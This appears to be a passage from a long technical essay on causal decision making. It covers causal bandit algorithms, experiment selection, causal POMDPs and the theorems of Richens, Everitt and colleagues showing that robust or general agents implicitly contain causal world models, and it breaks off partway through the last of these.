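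Their algorithm for N such factors, each with two values, spends half of the rounds only observing and the other half trying the settings that rarely occurred naturally. The difficulty depends on m, the smallest τ for which at most τ factors have a value with probability below 1/τ. The value of m ranges from 2, when every factor behaves like a fair coin, to N, when none ever varies by itself. The simple regret is of order √(m/T), up to a logarithmic factor, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Algorithms that ignore the graph have a simple regret of at least order √(N/T). With 50 factors, of which five never vary naturally and the rest are fair coins, m is 5, so knowing the graph cuts the number of rounds needed by roughly a factor of ten.

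In simulations, this advantage shrank as m approached N, and eventually an ordinary algorithm did better. The causal algorithm doesn't use rewards to choose its next action, so it keeps testing actions that already look bad.

Other graphs are harder because a variable's natural values may share causes with the reward. Observation may also never produce the combinations that an intervention would. If X₂ always copies X₁ and both affect the reward, an agent that only observes never sees what happens when they differ. For these graphs, Lattimore and colleagues reuse data by importance weighting. To estimate the reward of action a from rounds with other actions, the algorithm multiplies each reward by the probability of the observed values of the reward's parents under a, divided by their probability under the mix of actions tried. The agent must know in advance how every action affects those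 parents, which Lattimore and colleagues call "a somewhat limiting assumption".

### A partly known graph

In *Identifying Best Interventions through Online Importance Sampling*, Sen, Shanmugam and colleagues (2017) need to know only a small part of the causal graph. They consider a search engine company choosing between algorithms that predict which advertisements people will click. The company knows how each algorithm responds to a query and a set of advertisements, but not how the algorithm's output eventually affects revenue. Choosing an algorithm is a soft intervention, which changes how a variable V responds to its parents without fixing V's value.

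If P_k(V | pa) describes that response under algorithm k, the average revenue under k is

E_k[Y] = E_j[Y · P_k(V | pa) / P_j(V | pa)]

The company can therefore estimate the revenue from algorithm k while running algorithm j. The estimate is noisy if the two algorithms behave very differently, so Sen and colleagues limit the influence of large ratios. Their method works in phases and drops the clearly worse arms after each phase.

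In ordinary best-arm identification, the number of samples needed grows with the largest value of i/Δᵢ², where Δᵢ is the gap in mean reward between the best arm and the arm ranked i. Sen and colleagues replace i with a variance that can be much smaller when the arms share information. Their bound on the chance of picking the wrong arm falls exponentially with the number of samples.

One test of the method used a model fitted to measurements of proteins in single cells. The task was to find which of 15 simulated interventions on one protein most increased another. The algorithm could sample a default intervention freely but could use the other 14 only about √T times in total. In a difficult setting with few samples, it improved on two earlier methods by more than 65%. In another test, it searched about 3,000 ways of highlighting parts of an image to find which parts led a neural network to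 give a certain label. It estimated the results for all 3,000 from 2,500 runs with 200 others, without trying any of the 3,000.

### Bandits with an unknown graph

An agent that doesn't know the graph wastes effort on variables unrelated to the reward if it learns the whole graph before choosing actions. *Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph Structure* (Lu, Meisami and Tewari, 2021) instead uses the reward to guide the search. In its basic case, the graph is a tree in which every variable has at most one parent, and only one variable directly affects the reward. The agent knows from observational data which variables are connected, but not which way the arrows point.

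The algorithm intervenes on a central variable, chosen so that no branch around it contains more than half of the remaining candidates. If the reward doesn't change, the algorithm discards that variable and everything downstream of it. If the reward changes, the direct cause must be that variable or something downstream of it, so the algorithm discards the rest. With n variables, repeating this finds the direct cause in a number of interventions that grows only with log n. UCB then needs to compare only the K values of the direct cause.

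The cumulative regret is of order

K · max(1/Δ², 1/ε²) · d · (log n)² + √(KT)

where d is the largest number of neighbours of any variable. The first term is the cost of the search, and it doesn't grow with T apart from logarithmic factors. Ordinary algorithms have a regret of order √(nKT), ten times √(KT) when n is 100.

Δ and ε are the smallest effects that the algorithm has to detect. Every variable upstream of the direct cause must be able to change the average reward by at least Δ, and the effect along every arrow must be larger than ε. Lu and colleagues prove that if either condition is dropped, no algorithm can beat √(nKT) in the worst case. They also assume there are no hidden common causes.

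*Causal Bandits without Graph Learning* (Konobeev, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2023) removes the need to know the equivalence class in advance. Its algorithm also finds the reward's parents and then runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on them. *Linear Causal Bandits* (2024) covers soft interventions in linear models. Not knowing the graph adds a term to the regret that doesn't grow with T, and it multiplies another part of the regret by a factor that depends on how densely the variables are connected.

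### How much of the graph an agent needs

If no common causes are hidden and the agent can set all of the reward's parents, doing so is the best intervention. The rest of the graph then makes no difference to the best achievable reward. With hidden common causes, setting every parent can be a mistake. In Vassend's computer example, an agent that always set X would succeed about half the time, compared with 90% if it let X follow the hidden variable.

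Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim showed in 2018 how to use a known graph to list the sets of variables that might be worth setting, which they call possibly optimal minimal intervention sets. In the chain X → Z → Y, with two values for each variable and a hidden common cause of Z and Y, there are nine possible interventions, including doing nothing. Setting both X and Z gives the same result as setting Z alone. Doing nothing gives an average of the results of X = 0 and X = 1, so it can't beat the better of those two. The agent therefore has to try only four interventions, two on X and two on Z.

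This list depends on where the hidden causes are, which the agent may not know either. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2024) shows that discovering part of the graph is enough for sublinear regret, meaning that the average regret per round approaches zero. For example, the agent can ignore any variable with no path to the reward, because setting it doesn't affect the reward.

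An agent may not even need to find the parents. Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2025), in *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits*, describe a case where learning the parents conflicts with earning rewards. Every variable is 0 by default. The first k variables are the parents of all the others, and setting those k to 1 makes everything else 1 and produces the reward. An agent that has found this action sees every variable equal to 1, so it can't tell which ones produced the reward. Finding out requires other actions, which earn nothing. In cases like this, a method whose chance of misidentifying the parents falls as fast as exp(−T) must have regret that grows in proportion to T.

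An alternative is to try random settings. Suppose an agent can set ten two-valued variables at once, and only two of them affect the reward. A quarter of the 1,024 possible settings then give the best reward, so a random sample of 20 contains at least one of them more than 99% of the time. UCB, run on those 20 settings, can find a best one without learning which two variables matter. If the agent can set every variable and knows how many parents the reward has, its worst-case regret is of the same order, up to logarithmic factors, as if it knew which variables were the parents.

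The conflict weakens if every variable sometimes varies by itself, because the agent can then learn about the parents while playing the best action. Shahverdikondori and colleagues assume this, and also that there are no hidden common causes. In their experiments, their two algorithms had less than a twentieth of the regret of either Konobeev's method or standard UCB. But the algorithm that takes the reward's number of parents as an input counts a reward as evidence about any intervention that matches the observed values, even if the agent didn't set those values. This confuses observation with intervention, and the researchers acknowledge that it can cause high regret.

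An agent that finds a good setting in this way also learns little that it could use for a different goal. Learning the graph could still be worthwhile if the agent later wanted to affect another variable.

### Playing against Nature

Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2018), in *Playing against Nature*, describe an agent that learns a causal model while it makes decisions. They treat the environment as a player called Nature, which has no preferences and draws its moves from the true causal model. In each round:

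1. Nature sets the state of the environment, which the agent can't see.
2. The agent builds a causal model from its current beliefs and chooses the best action as if that model were true.
3. Nature draws the consequences from the true model.
4. The agent observes them and updates its beliefs.

The beliefs are Dirichlet distributions, which the agent can store as counts. For a variable with two values, such as whether a patient survives, it might start with a count of one for each value. If it then sees three patients survive and one die under the same conditions, the counts become four and two, and its estimated chance of survival is 4/6. The agent keeps separate counts for each combination of values of a variable's parents.

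In the test, a patient has disease A or B, and a doctor who doesn't know which one prescribes a pill or surgery. The treatment may cause a dangerous reaction, and survival depends on the disease, the treatment and the reaction. The doctor's estimate of survival is therefore

P(lives | do(treatment)) = Σ P(lives | disease, treatment, reaction) · P(reaction | treatment) · P(disease)

summed over the diseases and reactions. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues compared this agent with one that chose at random and one that used Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action without a causal model. Over 20 rounds, Q-learning did best, and the causal agent was no better than random until round 11. The causal agent was slightly ahead over 100 rounds, and the two were about equal over 200.

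The causal agent already had the correct graph and learned only the probabilities. The paper's subtitle mentions causal discovery, but the paper leaves learning an unknown structure to future work. The simulation also returned the most likely outcome of each treatment instead of sampling outcomes according to their probabilities. A treatment that saved 70% of patients would therefore appear to save all of them, and the agent would learn the wrong probabilities.

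A doctor who always takes the action that currently looks best also risks never operating again if the first few surgeries go badly, even if surgery is better on average. Thompson sampling reduces this risk by drawing a model at random from the agent's beliefs and acting as if it were true. In the course example, an official with p = 0.3 would put the next person on the course with probability 0.3. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun extended the method in 2014 to agents that don't know the causal model and treat their own actions as interventions.

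### Choosing the most informative experiment

An agent can also choose experiments for what they reveal. In the equivalence class that contains A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C, setting B identifies the graph, because only C changes in the first graph, only A in the second, and both in the third. Setting A can't tell the last two graphs apart, but it is enough for an agent that only wants to know whether A affects C.

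More generally, interventions identify a graph with no hidden common causes if, for every arrow, at least one experiment sets exactly one of its two ends. An agent that can set many variables at once may need only a few experiments. Suppose we give each of eight variables a different three-digit binary number, and in experiment i we set every variable whose i-th digit is 1 to a random value. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so three experiments are enough. A thousand variables would need ten, although each experiment might require a lot of data.

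Active Bayesian causal inference, which Christian Toth and colleagues proposed in 2022, combines Bayesian averaging with a choice of experiments. The agent keeps a probability for each possible causal model and states a query, such as the effect of X on Y. It then chooses the experiment with the largest expected information gain:

gain(e) = H(query) − E[H(query | result of e)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the answer is certain. In simulations, this approach needed less data than methods for learning the entire graph.

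An experiment can give more information about the structure yet be less useful for a decision. At p = 0.3, putting one random person on the course gives about 0.029 bits of information about whether A or B is true, and keeping one off gives about 0.024. An agent that wanted only to learn the structure would therefore put someone on the course. But we saw that the result of doing so can't change the decision, while the result of keeping someone off can.

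Information-directed sampling weighs learning against reward. In its simplest form, it picks the action with the smallest ratio of squared expected regret to information gained about which action is best. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) applies this approach to causal bandits. In the course example at p = 0.3, the method would keep people off the course, because doing so has an expected regret of 7.5, compared with 10.5 for enrolling them, and the two actions are about equally informative.

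*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to environments where the causal relations seem to change. For example, pushing a door opens it if it is unlocked and does nothing if it is locked. A single graph for all situations would miss this, so the agent sorts situations into types and learns a separate graph for each. It receives a curiosity reward equal to the total entropy of the possible arrows in the graph for its current type of situation, and it intervenes on variables to check the arrows. As written, the reward formula gives every intervention in a situation the same score, so it leads the agent to poorly understood situations but doesn't help it choose which variable to set there.

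In a simulated benchmark, the agent predicted unfamiliar states with 63% accuracy when two variables were noisy, compared with 58% for the best competing method. The results varied a lot (±14 and ±10 points), and the lead was usually smaller when more variables were noisy. With two noisy variables, removing the checks by intervention reduced accuracy from 63% to 48%, but in another test accuracy was slightly higher without them.

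### Planning with beliefs about a changed environment

In a bandit problem, every round starts afresh. In many real problems, actions also change the state of the environment, which the agent may see only in part. The standard model for these problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, add uncertainty about how the environment has changed since the agent learned its model. They represent a change as a soft intervention σ on one or more mechanisms.

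Their example is a delivery rover that learned its model in a city with mild weather and then must work elsewhere. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to the ground being icy. Moving forward works 90% of the time on dry ground and 30% of the time on ice. After one failed move, the probability of ice is 0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 0.875.

The rover might also have failed because it was stuck against a kerb, which is part of the state. The same observation bears on both possibilities, so the agent needs a joint belief b(s, σ) over states and shifts. After action a and observation o, the belief becomes

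b′(s′, σ) ∝ O(s′, o) · Σₛ b(s, σ) · T(s′ | s, a; σ)

where T is the transition function under shift σ, and O is 1 if the observation fits the new state and 0 otherwise. An agent that plans with this belief takes the value of information into account automatically, because it considers how each action would affect its later choices. It might test its brakes before a steep hill, for instance, even though the test slows it down.

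Ceriscioli and Mohan's main theorem is that, for a fixed number of steps, the best achievable value is a piecewise linear and convex function of the joint belief. The value in the course example has this form, since it is the larger of 45 + 20p and 60 − 20p, two straight lines that meet in a V at p = 0.375. Each possible plan contributes one line, and many POMDP algorithms store only the lines that are highest for some belief. Convexity means that free information never has a negative value for an agent that averages over the possibilities, whereas the maximin reasoner would have paid not to hear a friend's opinion.

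The theorem makes existing algorithms usable, but planning is still hard. Two actions and two possible observations already give about two billion different five-step plans. The agent must also start with a correct causal model of the original environment, so it only has to learn what has changed. The update treats the shift as permanent. Ceriscioli and Mohan give proofs but no experiments.

Data may also fail to determine the shift. If a fair coin starts landing heads 75% of the time, the shift may have turned half of the tails into heads, or it may have turned all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. A coin that always landed heads would still do so after the first change, but would land heads only 50% of the time after the second.

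### When experiments are costly or impossible

Regret bounds add up losses over many rounds, which makes sense only if the agent survives its mistakes and can try again. A doctor can't give the same patient both treatments from the same starting point, and someone who takes the course to find out whether it works has already paid for it. They have to rely on experiments with other people, whose circumstances may differ. Small effects also require larger trials. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed, which is why 1/Δ² and 1/ε² appear in the bound for unknown trees.

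Some variables, such as a person's persistence, can't be set at all. A trial of the course can still distinguish structure A from structure B, because it only has to break the link between the trait and enrolment. If officials can't assign the course either, they can send letters at random and use them as an instrument, although that may give only bounds on the effect. Sen and colleagues' reweighting can also estimate the results of forbidden interventions from permitted ones, if the agent knows how both affect the variable they act on.

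Many of these methods still depend on knowledge that an agent may lack. In *A Review of Causal Decision Making*, Ge, Cai and colleagues (2026) find that most existing studies assume either sophisticated prior knowledge or strong causal models. They also note that research on learning causal structure has focused on independent observations collected under a fixed policy, whereas an agent that learns by acting keeps changing its policy.

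Mechanisms can also change after the experiment, sometimes because of it. A small trial might correctly show that the course raises employment by 0.4, but once everybody has the certificate, the effect could fall below the 0.15 needed to justify the price.

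## Why adapting to changed environments requires a causal model

An agent that learns in one environment often has to act in another. A causal model helps it adjust, because an intervention replaces some of the model's probabilities and leaves the rest unchanged. In 2024 Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from those decisions. This suggests that agents need a causal model to adapt this well, even though many AI systems adapt to new tasks without explicitly learning one.

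Earlier work on transportability, the study of when causal findings carry over to a new population, had left open whether adapting to changed environments requires a causal model. It assumed that all of an agent's assumptions about its environment are constraints on the causal graph. Deep learning systems also use other regularities, which might have been enough for good decisions without a causal model.

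### The good regulator theorem

The idea that controlling a system requires a model of it is much older. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, and people often cite their theorem as proof of its title's claim. According to Richens and Everitt, the theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. John Wentworth pointed out in 2021 that this function may be trivial. If keeping a valve open is best in every state, a regulator that always keeps it open is optimal but contains no information about the system.

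Richens and Everitt present their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. Their result requires success in many environments instead of one, and it excludes tasks like the valve, where the same action is always best.

### Decision tasks and shifts

Richens and Everitt use a causal influence diagram to describe a task. This is a causal graph that includes the agent's decision D and utility U. The remaining variables, called chance variables, describe the environment. Arrows into D come from the variables the agent can see when it decides. A policy gives the probability of each decision for each combination of values the agent might see.

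Suppose a forecaster makes a bet (D) on whether a stranger will find work (Y), and gets a utility (U) of 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. The diagram has the arrows D → U and Y → U. Structure A adds X → Y, and structure B adds H → X and H → Y. The chance variables must include every common cause, so the trait H belongs in the diagram even though the forecaster can't see it.

The environment changes through local interventions. A local intervention replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where the rule f doesn't depend on any other variable. An ordinary intervention such as do(X = 1) is local because its f always gives 1. Swapping the two values of X is also local. If X records whether someone enrols, a swap means that everyone who would have enrolled stays away and everyone else enrols. After a swap, X still depends on its usual causes.

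Richens and Everitt chose local interventions because we can define them without knowing the causal graph. We couldn't do this for an intervention that made Y depend on X, for example, because it would make no sense if Y were a cause of X.

A mixture of local interventions applies each of several interventions with a given probability. For example, if everybody takes a course, no single local intervention could reduce that to half the population, but an equal mixture of do(X = 1) and do(X = 0) could. Mixtures can produce any probability distribution over the chance variables. They don't cover changes to the utility function, the appearance of new variables, or selection bias, such as when records start to include only people who answered a survey.

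The task must be unmediated, meaning that the decision doesn't affect any variable that in turn affects the utility. The forecaster's task qualifies because betting on strangers doesn't affect whether they find jobs. Most classification tasks qualify too, but deciding whether to take the course is a mediated task. The task must also have domain dependence, meaning that no single policy is best for every probability distribution over the environment. Otherwise an agent could keep the same policy after every shift and still act optimally.

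### The three theorems

The theorems concern the ancestors of the utility, which are all the variables with a directed path to it.

- Theorem 1: for almost all tasks that meet these conditions, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions identify the causal graph over the utility's ancestors and the probabilities attached to it.
- Theorem 2: if the agent's regret is at most δ under every such shift, its policies identify an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ.
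- Theorem 3: conversely, a causal model that includes all common causes is enough to find an optimal policy for any utility function of its variables, under any soft intervention. If the model's probabilities have small errors, the regret grows in proportion to them.

"Almost all" means that the exceptions have probability zero if we draw the task's probabilities and utilities at random from a smooth distribution. An exception can arise when a variable affects only the spread of Y and the utility depends only on Y's average, because changing that variable then never changes the best decision.

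The policies contain this much information even though the agent only has to compare the expected utilities of its decisions. The full set of optimal policies is enough to answer every interventional question about the variables it covers, whereas observational data almost never are, according to the causal hierarchy theorem. An observer could also use the recovered model for a different goal. In structure A, an observer can work out chances of 0.8 and 0.4 from the forecaster's bets, and somebody deciding whether to enrol needs those two numbers.

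### Reading a causal model from bets

The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. The forecaster is told that the environment undergoes do(X = 1) with probability q and do(Y = 0) otherwise. If p is the chance of work under do(X = 1), the overall chance of work is q · p, because nobody finds work under do(Y = 0). The forecaster should therefore bet on "work" when q · p is above one half, so it switches at q = 1/(2p). An observer who sees the switch at q = 0.625 can conclude that p is 0.8, as in structure A, while a switch at about 0.833 means that p is 0.6, as in structure B.

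The observer then does the same for do(X = 0). In structure A, most people don't find work under this intervention, so the forecaster starts with the opposite bet and the observer mixes in do(Y = 1) instead.

| | Structure A | Structure B |
|---|---|---|
| Switching point for do(X = 1) | 0.625 | 0.833 |
| Implied P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 1)) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Switching point for do(X = 0) | 0.833, with do(Y = 1) | 0.833, with do(Y = 0) |
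| Implied P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 0)) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The two probabilities differ in structure A, so the course affects employment there. In structure B they are equal.

Other utility functions require a slightly longer calculation. Let Δ be the advantage of the second decision over the first under the intervention that makes the second one best. Under the original shift, the second decision's expected utility minus the first's is then Δ · (1 − 1/q), where q is the switching point. For the bet in structure A, Δ = 1 and the difference is 1 − 1/0.625 = −0.6, which is the 0.2 expected from betting on "no work" minus the 0.8 expected from betting on "work". Domain dependence ensures that some intervention reverses the decision, and the observer can find it from the utility function.

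Richens and Everitt recover the rest of the model by working backwards from the utility. To find a variable's parents, the observer sets all the other variables and checks whether changing one of them changes the variable's probabilities. In structure B, the forecaster switches at about 0.588 when H is set to 1, which implies that 85% of people with the trait find work. When H is set to 0, the forecaster switches at about 0.769, which implies that 35% of people without it do. Setting X as well changes neither number, so H is Y's only parent.

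The observer can now calculate how common the unobserved trait is. When do(Y = 0) is the only intervention mixed in, the switching point is 0.833, so the overall employment rate must be 0.6. The share of people with the trait is then (0.6 − 0.35)/(0.85 − 0.35) = 0.5.

Enrolment is an ancestor of the utility in structure B only if the forecaster sees it before betting. Suppose the forecaster does see it, and the intervention is do(H = 1) with probability q and do(X = 1, Y = 0) otherwise. After seeing that someone enrolled, the forecaster switches bets at about q = 0.613, because people with the trait don't always enrol. The observer can work out from this value that 90% of people with the trait enrol.

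*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition behind these steps. To control the utility under all kinds of disturbance, an agent must account for how the utility's parents affect it, how their parents affect them, and so on through everything upstream.

### Agents that make mistakes

No real agent is optimal in every environment, so suppose the forecaster's regret is never more than 0.1. In structure A they may switch anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875, since either bet is good enough in that range. An observer who sees a switch at 0.625 can conclude only that the chance of work under do(X = 1) is between 0.72 and 0.88. A switch at 0.833 under do(X = 0) implies a chance of work between 0.34 and 0.46. The ranges don't overlap, so the course must affect employment.

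If the true chances were 0.65 and 0.6, the ranges would be about 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.54 to 0.66. These overlap, so the observer would leave out the arrow from X to Y. The recovered graph can therefore omit weak causal relations, but it contains no false ones. If the regret bound is large enough, even an agent that chooses at random would satisfy it, so the result would imply nothing about the agent's causal model.

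Richens and Everitt tested the recovery method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables. They chose the probabilities, the utilities and the direction of the arrow between the hidden variables at random. The simulated agent took the better decision unless the worse one was within the regret bound, in which case it picked at random. With a bound equal to 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method found the right graph in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors in the graph and the probabilities appeared to grow more slowly than the regret bound.

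The simulation shows that the method tolerates fairly large mistakes, at least with two variables. It provides no evidence about trained agents, because the researchers calculated the agent's decisions from the true causal model.

### Known shifts and retraining

In the main version of the result, the agent knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. She can't experiment on them, so she must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases affect symptoms to assess the patients' risks.

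The theorem assumes that the agent is told how its environment has shifted. Richens and Everitt point out that the result also covers agents that aren't told, because an agent that copes without this information could receive it and ignore it. Any knowledge needed for known shifts is therefore needed for unknown ones. An agent that isn't told must also work out what has changed, which is why the planning method of Ceriscioli and Mohan tracks beliefs about the shift as well as the state.

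Retraining matters more, because a forecaster who knows nothing about causes could place practice bets in each new environment and keep the bet that wins more often. With enough practice, they would switch bets near q = 0.625 in structure A, and an observer could recover the same causal model from their policies. But the forecaster would not have known that model beforehand, because the information came from the new environments. Richens and Everitt's claim about what agents must have learned covers only agents that adapt without retraining.

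Such an agent must also cope with shifts in every variable that causally affects its utility, including variables it can't observe, and with all mixtures of those shifts. Few real agents could do this. For example, an experienced forecaster might not know what to bet if somebody reversed the persistence of the entire population.

Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts still have some causal knowledge, though they don't prove how much. The course example suggests this knowledge could be very coarse. In structure B, a forecaster who faces only do(X = 1) and do(X = 0), without mixtures, bets on "work" under both interventions. In structure A, they bet on "work" under do(X = 1) and "no work" under do(X = 0). These bets distinguish the two structures, but they reveal only whether each chance of work is above one half.

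### Recovering a model and using one

Richens and Everitt describe a robust agent's policy as informationally equivalent to a causal model, because anything that can be worked out from the model can also be worked out from the policy. This doesn't show that the agent represents the model internally or uses it to decide. A forecaster could succeed with a memorised list of switching points, such as 0.625 for do(X = 1). The observer turns those numbers into a causal model by solving equations, but the forecaster may be unable to, and might also fail at a new task for which the recovered model would be sufficient.

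Such a list would soon become too long. A two-valued variable has four local interventions, including the one that changes nothing, so 20 such variables allow about a trillion combinations, even without mixtures. An agent with limited memory would have to exploit some structure in the environment, and the causal model is an obvious candidate. I find this argument plausible, but it is separate from the theorem, which places no limit on the agent's memory or on how it computes its decisions.

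*robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, a post on LessWrong, tries to close part of this gap. It models policies as finite automata, machines that move between a fixed number of internal states. The post derives an upper limit on how robust an "unstructured" policy can be, then shows that the automata of policies above this limit must have a similar feature. This allows an inference about an agent's internal structure from its behaviour alone, although finding a shared feature of automata is a much weaker result than recovering a causal graph.

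Richens and Everitt hope that researchers will be able to extract causal models from capable AI systems whose workings nobody understands, such as those that control plasmas. Researchers have also defined harm, intent and deception in causal terms, and applying those definitions to an AI system requires a causal model of its environment. The recovery method is attractive for this purpose because it doesn't depend on how the agent works inside. But the observer must know the utility function, the full list of chance variables, and what the agent would do under every shift. In a complicated environment, getting this information could be harder than learning the causal model directly.

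### What training can produce

The theorem describes what a robust agent must have learned, but it doesn't imply that any training process will produce one. Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, because it can't generalise fully without one. But they acknowledge that this incentive is useless if the model can't be identified from the training data.

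The records of enrolment and employment are data of this kind. Suppose a forecaster learns only from these records and must bet on whether a person will have work after officials close the course, which is do(X = 0). The chance of work is then 0.4 in structure A and 0.6 in structure B. Betting on "work" has a regret of 0.2 if A is true, and betting on "no work" has the same regret if B is true. Choosing between the bets with a coin flip gives an average regret of 0.1 in both structures. No learning algorithm can guarantee a lower average regret from such records alone, however much data or computing power it has.

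The same limit applies to machine-learning systems that must classify examples after a shift. Richens and Everitt consider a system that learns the joint distribution of features X and labels Y, and must then adapt to changes to both. This requires determining whether the labels cause the features or the reverse, which is usually impossible from the joint distribution alone. Unlabelled examples from the new environment can help, because if a change to Y alters the distribution of X, then Y must be a cause of X.

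An agent can still bet correctly by luck after the course closes, if its built-in assumptions happen to favour structure A and A is true. The theorem also covers this agent, because its policies contain the right causal model even though the data gave it no reason to prefer that model.

### When actions affect the environment

To simplify their proofs, Richens and Everitt excluded mediated tasks, in which the agent's actions affect its environment, but they expected their results to extend to these tasks. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove such an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their algorithm recovers the causal model from an agent's optimal policies in these tasks.

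*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), an earlier workshop paper, explains the algorithm. One of its examples is a sprinkler controller that knows the month but can't see whether it has rained. The controller gains utility if the grass is wet and loses utility if it uses water. The task is mediated because turning on the sprinkler wets the grass.

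The method again uses switching points in a second example, where the agent's action affects a variable B and the agent earns 1 if its action matches another variable, A. The observer wants to know whether B affects A. When the intervention is do(B = 0) with probability q and do(A = 1) otherwise, the agent switches actions at q = 5/7, so the chance that A is 0 under do(B = 0) must be 0.7. Under do(B = 1) that chance is 0.1, so B is a cause of A.

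The workshop paper requires the observer to know in advance, among other things, which chance variables the action directly affects and the probabilities of those variables given their parents. For someone deciding whether to take the course, employment is one of those variables, so the observer would already have to know the course's effect on employment, which is the main thing anyone would want to learn.

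A calculation shows why some assumption of this kind is necessary. Let p₁ and p₀ be the chances of finding work with and without the course. Suppose the environment stays as it is with probability q, and otherwise nobody finds work. Enrolling is then worth 100q · p₁ − 15 and staying away is worth 100q · p₀, so the person should enrol if q · (p₁ − p₀) is above 0.15. Only the difference between the two chances affects the best choice, and this is also true for every other local shift in employment. If the true chances are 0.8 and 0.4, someone who believes they are 0.7 and 0.3 has the wrong causal model but is perfectly robust, because they still make the best choice under every shift. A different utility function might make another combination of p₁ and p₀ matter, but with two actions and two outcomes the choices never reveal both values.

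In a mediated task, robust behaviour alone doesn't always identify the whole causal model. It may identify only what the agent needs for its own decisions, such as the difference the course makes.

If several agents share an environment and the direct effects are given, an observer can use the method of Ceriscioli and Mohan to find the causal model from the policies of one robust agent, and then calculate the best policies for all the others. The observer treats the other agents' decisions as chance variables with fixed policies. The method also works for POMDPs, the planning problems in which an agent sees only part of the state. The observer applies it to two consecutive time steps to obtain the transition function, which must be the same at every step. If it isn't, the result can be misleading. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's example, an irrigation system has no effect during the rainy season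 because the soil is already wet, so an observer who applied the method to two rainy days would infer that irrigation never affects soil moisture.

The computing time grows exponentially with the number of variables. For 20 binary variables, one term in Ceriscioli and Mohan's estimate is about 9 × 10¹⁵. Their workshop paper also assumes optimal policies, whereas Richens and Everitt allow some regret.

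*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) does not assume optimality in a related setting. It also turns prediction into a series of two-way bets, and shows that a low-regret agent can't place much probability on the wrong ones. When the agent sees the whole state, its choices approximately determine the transition function under interventions. When it sees only part of the state, it must have something like a memory of its beliefs.

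### Predicting an agent from one environment

Observers often want to predict what an agent will do in a new environment after seeing it in only one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how far this is possible.

A forecaster sees whether each person enrolled in the course and then bets on whether that person will work. In the original environment, the forecaster bets on "work" for people who took the course and "no work" for everyone else, whether they believe in structure A or structure B. An observer therefore can't tell which structure the forecaster believes in from any number of these bets. The two beliefs lead to different bets only after a shift. If the course closes, a forecaster who believes in A bets on "no work" and one who believes in B bets on "work".

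One proof by Bellot and his co-authors uses the same idea as the bounds on the effect of the course. They construct a causal model that matches all the agent's observed interactions. When somebody sets a variable Z to a value it would not naturally have had, the model makes the outcome 0 for one value of Z and 1 for the other. Applied to the course, this gives the most harmful effect that the records allow, where the chance of work is 0.4 with the course and 0.7 without it.

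If the observer knows only that the forecaster has some causal model that fits the records, the forecaster's estimates could be anywhere within the earlier bounds, 0.4 to 0.9 under do(X = 1) and 0.2 to 0.7 under do(X = 0). Both ranges include 0.5, so the observer can't predict either bet. The observer can predict a bet when the shift is small. For example, if 90% of people had originally enrolled and 80% of them had found work, the range under do(X = 1) would be 0.72 to 0.82, and any forecaster whose model fits the records would bet on "work".

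## What pursuing many goals requires an agent to know

The 2024 theorem of Richens and Everitt concerns an agent that keeps the same goal while its environment changes. Many AI agents instead stay in one environment and receive many different goals, as a household robot does when people give it instructions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such an agent handles long enough goals well, an observer can use its choices to reconstruct the transition function, the chance of each next state after each action. The transition function is a different kind of causal knowledge from the causal graph in the 2024 theorem, and it isn't enough for some decisions.

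The result bears on an old dispute in robotics and AI. In 1991 Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require explicit representations, because the world is its own best model. Model-free agents, which learn what to do without separately learning to predict, can now perform a wide range of tasks. Richens and colleagues asked whether such agents can avoid learning a world model altogether.

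### Environments, goals and failure rates

The environment is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, with fixed probabilities. The agent sees the whole state. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible accidents.

Suppose an employment adviser sees unemployed clients one at a time. The adviser decides whether to enrol each client on the course, and the client either finds work or doesn't before the next one arrives. Clients don't choose for themselves, so the chance that an enrolled client finds work is 0.8 in structure A and 0.6 in structure B.

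The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next time step or eventually. A sequential goal is a series of these simple goals in a fixed order, and its depth n is the number of simple goals in the series. A composite goal combines several sequential goals, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of actions, or find an engineer and report the fault.

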